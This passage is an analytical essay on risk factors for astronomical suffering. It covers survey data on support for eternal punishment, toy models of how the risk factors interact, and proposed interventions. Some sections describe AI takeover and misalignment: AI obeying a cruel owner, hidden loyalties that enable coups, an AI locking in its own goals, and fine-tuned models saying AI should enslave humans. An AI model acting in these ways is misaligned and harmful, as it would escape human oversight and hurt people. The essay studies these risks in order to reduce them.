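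Baumann's main defence is that deliberate killings show what people ultimately want. Advanced technology could end hunger and disease, so a growing share of the remaining suffering would be suffering that someone wants. A nature lover might accept a wilderness without pain, but a fanatic who wants enemies to suffer would reject any alternative in which they didn't.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the prediction about technology is doubtful. Although deaths from infectious disease have fallen since 1800, technology has helped factory farming grow enormously, and factory farming causes suffering only as a by-product.

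### A survey about eternal punishment

A sadist enjoys other people's pain, while a fanatic may believe that inflicting it is morally good. Althaus points out that the fanatic's "wrongdoers" may include everyone outside the ideology, which usually means most of humanity. To find out how common such attitudes are, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

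The researchers kept the answers of 1,084 people who had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and given a plausible age. They also dropped people whose answers clearly contradicted each other, such as someone who said that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

One statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. To meet the researchers' test, respondents had to agree with it, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan met the test, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

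Requiring all three answers greatly reduces the share of respondents who qualify. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met the full test. Many people apparently agreed with the statement without thinking it through. Pakistan also had the worst data, since just 13% of its respondents passed the initial filters.

The differences between countries are hard to interpret because the American and British respondents came from one online recruitment service and the rest from another. The samples also don't represent their countries' populations. Some people may have hurried through the questions to earn more per hour. Respondents who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism, but the correlation was weak (0.25).

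So the exact percentages don't deserve much trust. But the survey is some evidence that there are people who want endless torture, since the respondents who met the test answered three differently worded questions consistently. It doesn't show how many of them would go through with it. Someone who condemns evil people in a questionnaire might be horrified by a single real victim. Althaus, Harris and colleagues worry that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove this safeguard, because its owner would only have to state a preference and never see the result.

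### When AI serves a cruel owner

Aligning an AI system with its user makes things worse if the user is a sadistic dictator. An AI system that served Stalin faithfully would have reason to torture his enemies, whereas one that ignored his wishes might be dangerous but would have no particular reason to torture them.

Some researchers have suggested that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected carefully. Althaus, Harris and colleagues doubt that this would help with fanatics, who may see changing their minds as a sin. A religious fanatic's ideal self may be more devout rather than more open-minded. Training AI on fixed moral principles would be safer if sensible people chose the principles, but a fanatical government could choose its own.

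Advanced AI could also make a dictatorship permanent. Althaus, Harris and colleagues note that internal protest has never brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A dictator who could extend his life, or run a copy of his mind on a computer, might escape death, and strong defences might keep foreign armies out.

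Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. The leaders of a company or government might build AI systems that obey only them, hide such loyalties in systems that other people rely on, or keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

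People can plot a coup without being cruel, and most people who want power probably don't want to torture anyone. But malevolent and fanatical people seem more willing to attempt a coup, and they would do far more damage if they succeeded.

There are also reasons to think that fanatics will lose. Althaus, Harris and colleagues identify only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Dogma also hinders science. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". However, a fanatic who takes over a country with advanced AI, or steals the technology, doesn't need to be good at inventing it. And even without winning, fanatics who held just 1% of a civilisation spread across the stars could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

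### Malevolent traits in AI systems

An AI system might also behave malevolently even if its owner is not cruel. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved in some humans because they were useful in certain situations, and that training could favour similar behaviour in AI. Suppose developers train two systems in a game where only the difference between their scores counts. Taking a point from the opponent helps as much as gaining one, so training rewards spite. A system that kept this habit in real negotiations might hurt others without benefiting itself.

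Taylor (2025), whose work Althaus, Harris and colleagues summarise, lists traits that would make powerful AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks. They include vengefulness, a taste for risk, a tendency to make large threats and a lack of the skills to calm conflicts. Many fanatics have nearly all of these traits.

Experiments on language models suggest that malicious behaviour can appear without anyone training for it directly. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to traits such as "evil", and could strengthen or weaken a trait by changing its pattern.

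A model that produces cruel sentences may be imitating villains from its training data rather than aiming to cause suffering. But if it controlled weapons or negotiated on behalf of a government, it could still do as much harm as a real villain.

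## How the factors combine and what they recommend

Baumann claims that risk is superlinear, meaning that it grows faster than in proportion to the number of risk factors. In 2019 he guessed that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with only one. In 2022 he wrote that two factors make an s-risk more than twice as likely as one does. He also claims that most of the expected harm lies in worlds where several factors coincide.

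### Why the factors might interact

The risk factors can cause one another. In examples Ajantaival quotes from the revised essay, polarisation and conflict can help a malevolent person rise to power, and a malevolent dictator would probably obstruct efforts to prevent s-risks.

A good condition can also offset a bad one. In the 2019 version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann suggests that basic rules against deliberate harm and threats could prevent the worst outcomes even in a bitterly divided world. If many influential people work on s-risks, they may find a way to avoid the worst outcomes even when everything else is going badly. Without advanced technology, even the cruellest ruler can cause only limited harm.

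These reasons support different claims. If factors cause one another, they will often occur together, but they won't necessarily do more damage together. If good conditions can offset bad ones, a factor does more damage when other factors are present, but worlds with several factors may still be rare.

Factors can also substitute for one another, which Baumann's examples leave out. An industry that depends on suffering minds needs only technology and indifference. If indifference has already made such an industry nearly certain, a sadistic ruler can't make an s-risk much more likely, though he could make it worse. Some factors may even exclude one another, since a dictator who conquered the whole world would end wars between states.

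### A toy model

Some invented numbers show how strong the factors must be for Baumann's claims to hold. Suppose the risk is 0.1% when no factor is present and each factor multiplies it by *r*, so the risk with *k* factors is 0.1% × *r*ᵏ.

Two factors are then more than twice as risky as one only if *r*² > 2*r*, which means *r* must exceed 2. Four factors are more than four times as risky as one if *r*⁴ > 4*r*, which means *r* must exceed about 1.59. The 2022 claim therefore requires a larger *r*. If *r* is 1.8, for example, four factors are almost six times as risky as one, but two are only 1.8 times as risky.

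Whether risk is superlinear also depends on whether we count the total risk or only what the factors add to it. If *r* is 1.5, one factor raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%, and two raise it to 0.225%. The total with two factors is less than double the total with one, but the added risk is two and a half times as large, at 0.125 percentage points rather than 0.05. The added risk is superlinear for any *r* above 1. Baumann's wording refers to the total.

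To test the claim about coincidence, we also need to know how common the factors are. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being present, independently of the others.

| Factors present | Probability | Risk if *r* = 1.5 | Share of all risk | Risk if *r* = 3 | Share of all risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41.0% | 0.10% | 28.0% | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.15% | 42.0% | 0.3% | 32.0% |
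| 2 | 15.4% | 0.23% | 23.6% | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.34% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.51% | 0.6% | 8.1% | 3.4% |

Worlds with two or more factors have a combined probability of 18%. They account for about 57% of the risk if *r* is 3, but only 30% if *r* is 1.5. They account for more than half only if *r* exceeds about 2.5. Worlds with all four factors are so rare that they add little risk even when *r* is 3, so someone who accepts these numbers should worry mostly about worlds with two or three.

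### Correlated factors and the role of technology

The factors are probably not independent, since Baumann expects them to cause one another. In the most extreme case, 20% of worlds have all four factors and the rest have none. Each factor is as common as before, but worlds with several factors now account for 56% of the risk if *r* is 1.5 and 95% if *r* is 3. If *r* is 3, the average risk also rises from 0.38% to 1.7%.

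If the factors are correlated strongly enough, most of the risk can lie in worlds where they coincide, even if their effects don't multiply. If each factor added 0.1 percentage points, the worlds with all four would still carry 56% of the risk. Real correlations are surely weaker than in this example, but Baumann could be right that the risk is concentrated in those worlds even if he is wrong that the factors combine superlinearly.

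Technology needs separate treatment because it may be a precondition for s-risks. Suppose an s-risk is impossible without advanced technology, has a 0.1% chance with it, and becomes *r* times as likely with each of the other three factors. Worlds with at least two of the four factors then account for 62% of the risk even if *r* is only 1.5. That figure is high partly because every world with any risk already has technology as one factor. Worlds with at least two of the other three factors account for 18% of the risk when *r* is 1.5 and 39% when it is 3.

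Technology may also determine how bad an s-risk is. If technology makes outcomes a thousand times worse and hostility makes them three times as likely, the expected suffering is 3,000 times greater. This is the best argument for multiplying the factors, because it doesn't require technology and hostility to affect each other. The argument doesn't apply to hostility and malevolence, because both act mainly on probability.

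History offers some indirect evidence that the risk factors multiply. Vinding (2022) notes in *Reasoned Politics* that a few especially bad wars and natural disasters have caused most of the deaths from such events. Factors that multiply could produce this pattern, but so could other processes. The pattern therefore supports Vinding's recommendation to concentrate on the worst outcomes more strongly than it supports any particular account of what causes them.

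### Which interventions address which factors

In 2021, Baumann listed the most promising ways to reduce s-risks. He didn't organise them by risk factor, but they fit the four factors roughly as follows.

| Risk factor | Interventions |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced technology and space colonisation | Rules for settling space; spreading capabilities so that no single actor can cause an s-risk |
| Lack of adequate prevention | A wider moral circle; ethical views that give priority to suffering; worst-case AI safety; building a movement that can act later |
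| Conflict and hostility | Less political polarisation; better public debate; laws against threats and extortion; research on bargaining; surrogate goals |
| Malevolent actors | Keeping malevolent people out of power; stronger democracies that resist permanent totalitarian rule |

Technology is the first factor on the list but has the weakest remedies. Baumann rules out trying to stop technological progress altogether, because it would be very controversial, and he sees no concrete way to spread capabilities safely. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that anyone who lobbies against space exploration will face people who lobby for it, and both sides may waste their effort.

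The remedies for conflict are more concrete. To reduce polarisation, Baumann mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting. He also wants legal researchers to work out how bans on extortion could keep working in very different circumstances, such as conflicts between AI systems or between settlements in space. Existing bans seem to work fairly well, but they depend on courts and police that may not exist in those circumstances.

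In the toy model, these interventions matter most where other risk factors are present. If *r* is 3, removing one factor from a world with four lowers the risk from 8.1% to 2.7%, a drop of 5.4 percentage points. In a world with only one factor, removing it lowers the risk by 0.2 points. So a programme to keep sadists out of power would do much more good in a polarised country with advanced AI than in a stable one without it, if it worked equally well in both. It may work less well in the polarised country, where reforms are harder to agree on.

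### Keeping every factor moderately low

Because the factors interact, Ajantaival concludes that we should keep all of them at relatively safe levels instead of trying to eliminate any one. The proposal builds on the "bounding approach" in *Reasoned Politics*, where Vinding pictures a many-dimensional landscape of risks in which each generation strengthens a wall between humanity and the dangerous regions. We may not know exactly where those regions are, but some policies keep us away from many of them at once. Vinding suggests judging a policy by its combined effect on cooperation, people's values and society's capacity to reduce suffering.

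Multiplication alone doesn't favour this approach. Suppose each factor triples the risk at full strength, and each quarter of its strength multiplies the risk by the same amount. With all four factors at full strength, the risk is 8.1%. Eliminating one factor lowers it to 2.7%, and so does weakening all four by a quarter.

Costs can change which approach is better. The last traces of polarisation are probably much harder to remove than the first quarter. If the cost of weakening a factor rises with the square of the reduction, the money needed to eliminate one factor could instead halve all four, which would lower the risk to 0.9%.

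Uncertainty about the factors is also a reason to spread the effort. Suppose one of the four factors multiplies the risk by 81 and the others have no effect, but we don't know which one it is. Eliminating a factor at random leaves an average risk of 6.1%, because we pick the wrong one three times out of four. Weakening all four by a quarter reduces the risk to 2.7%, whichever factor is responsible.

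Other assumptions favour eliminating one factor. If the multiplier rises linearly with a factor's strength, from 1 at zero to 3 at full strength, weakening all four factors by a quarter leaves a risk of 3.9%, while eliminating one leaves 2.7%. Moderate improvements may also fall short of a threshold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers doubling altruism from 1% to 2% and finds that this would prevent disaster only if the private benefit of using a destructive technology fell within that narrow range.

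So the case for keeping all the risk factors moderately low depends less on how the factors interact than on our ignorance and on each factor getting harder to reduce the lower it is. Both assumptions seem realistic. The proposal is for society as a whole, and Ajantaival accepts that each person may do best by specialising. For example, a lawyer can spend a career on extortion law while others work on animal welfare.

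### Nobody can check the list against patients

Even in medicine, where researchers can study patients, a risk factor may not be a cause. LibreTexts' *Risk Factors and Protective Factors* gives the example of youth as a risk factor for motorcycle crashes. Being young doesn't itself cause crashes, but young riders may be less experienced or more inclined to show off.

Some of Baumann's factors could be like youth in this respect. If polarisation is mostly a symptom of distrust in institutions, voting reform might reduce polarisation in parliaments without making an s-risk less likely, and nobody could run a trial to find out.

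Vinding grants that any such list will be imperfect and that we must rely heavily on theory where data are scarce. That is a reasonable defence of the individual factors, which have some historical support, but a much weaker defence of the claims about how they interact. The US National Institutes of Health, in *Understanding Health Risks*, tells patients only that more risk factors mean greater risk, but Baumann needs to know how much greater. In the toy model with independent factors, his claims fail if *r* is 1.5 and hold if *r* is 3, and we could not distinguish those two values using any historical record.

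### When one remedy undoes another

Strong enforcement would help against rogue actors but could also help a dictator. Bostrom describes an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert officers to suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Such policing, combined with effective global governance, could protect civilisation from most dangerous technologies.

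Bostrom admits that surveillance could also protect despots from rebellion, and that a harmful ideology that captured a world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He leaves these dangers mostly aside because they are well known, so he doesn't argue in the paper that surveillance would be good on balance.

In the toy model, the balance can easily change. If *r* is 3 and global enforcement eliminates hostility while nothing else changes, the average risk falls from 0.38% to 0.27%. But a malevolent ruler who controls the enforcement system would be more dangerous than one who controls a single country. If such a ruler multiplies the risk by 6 instead of 3, the average risk is 0.39%, slightly higher than the original 0.38%, even though a malevolent ruler is no more likely to take power.

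Baumann recommends both maintaining the rule of law and avoiding totalitarian lock-in, a permanent totalitarian power structure. The two aims are compatible if the law also binds the people who enforce it. Independent courts can stop a president as well as convict an extortionist, but a surveillance system may do only what its owner wants. This suggests building safeguards against malevolent leaders before giving anyone global enforcement powers. That order may be hard to keep, since Bostrom expects demand for surveillance to be strongest after an attack destroys a few cities.

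### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that we don't know whether any intervention makes the long-run future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. For example, voting reform might reduce polarisation but also help a country develop dangerous technology sooner, and nobody knows what its effects would be centuries later.

Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, replies with an analogy to chess. Players can't foresee how a game will unfold, but they know not to lose pieces without good reason. Similarly, we might know that it helps to promote cooperation and concern for suffering, and to build a movement that can act later. Vinding concedes that aims covering all sentient beings are much broader than winning a game, and that broader aims bring more uncertainty about strategies. But in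 many video games the best strategies, such as gathering resources, would stay the same however large the game became.

The analogy is weak because of a lack of feedback more than a difference in scale. Chess players know which strategies work because people have recorded who won millions of games, whereas nobody has seen how even one civilisation's long-term future turned out.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, proposed in 2023 to focus on foreseeable lock-in. If the world may soon enter one of two lasting states, and one is much more prone to s-risks, we need to predict only how our actions affect which state comes about, not everything that happens over the following million years. An AI system that defeats its rivals and makes its own goals permanent could create such a state. On this view, the risk factors matter most in the years before lock-in,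 while people can still change them. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are more dangerous.

By 2026, DiGiovanni had become more pessimistic. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that we have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another only if we have grounds to expect its total consequences to be better, and that our understanding of those consequences is too coarse to give us such grounds for any pair of actions. We can't assume that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out, because every newly discovered effect would upset the balance. The argument also applies to lock-in, since we have only a rough idea of how good different lasting states would be and whether our efforts would lead to the right one.

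The enforcement example shows why this argument is strong. Whether global policing helped or hurt depended on whether a malevolent ruler multiplied the risk by 3 or by 6, and both numbers were invented. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. The boundary is indeed vague, and we may understand some items on Baumann's list well enough to make one. It is much harder to imagine how sadism among the powerful could reduce suffering than how global policing could increase it. But DiGiovanni could answer that we have to judge actual programmes to combat sadism, with all their side effects, and not just the absence of sadism.

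In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless but argues that we could still act if we were. A general who can stop his soldiers from torturing people should do so, whatever happens in a million years. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might put 95% credence in a view that counts all consequences and 5% in one that counts only those we can realistically assess. If we are clueless, the first view gives no guidance, so the consequentialist can act on the second.

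This reply supports the general aim of reducing suffering more than it supports work on s-risks. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, which allows for expansion into space, virtually all the value we can influence lies within the next 10,000 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so in that time we could not reach most of the planets that make space colonisation so alarming. The period could still include dictators, wars and vast numbers of artificial minds on or near Earth.
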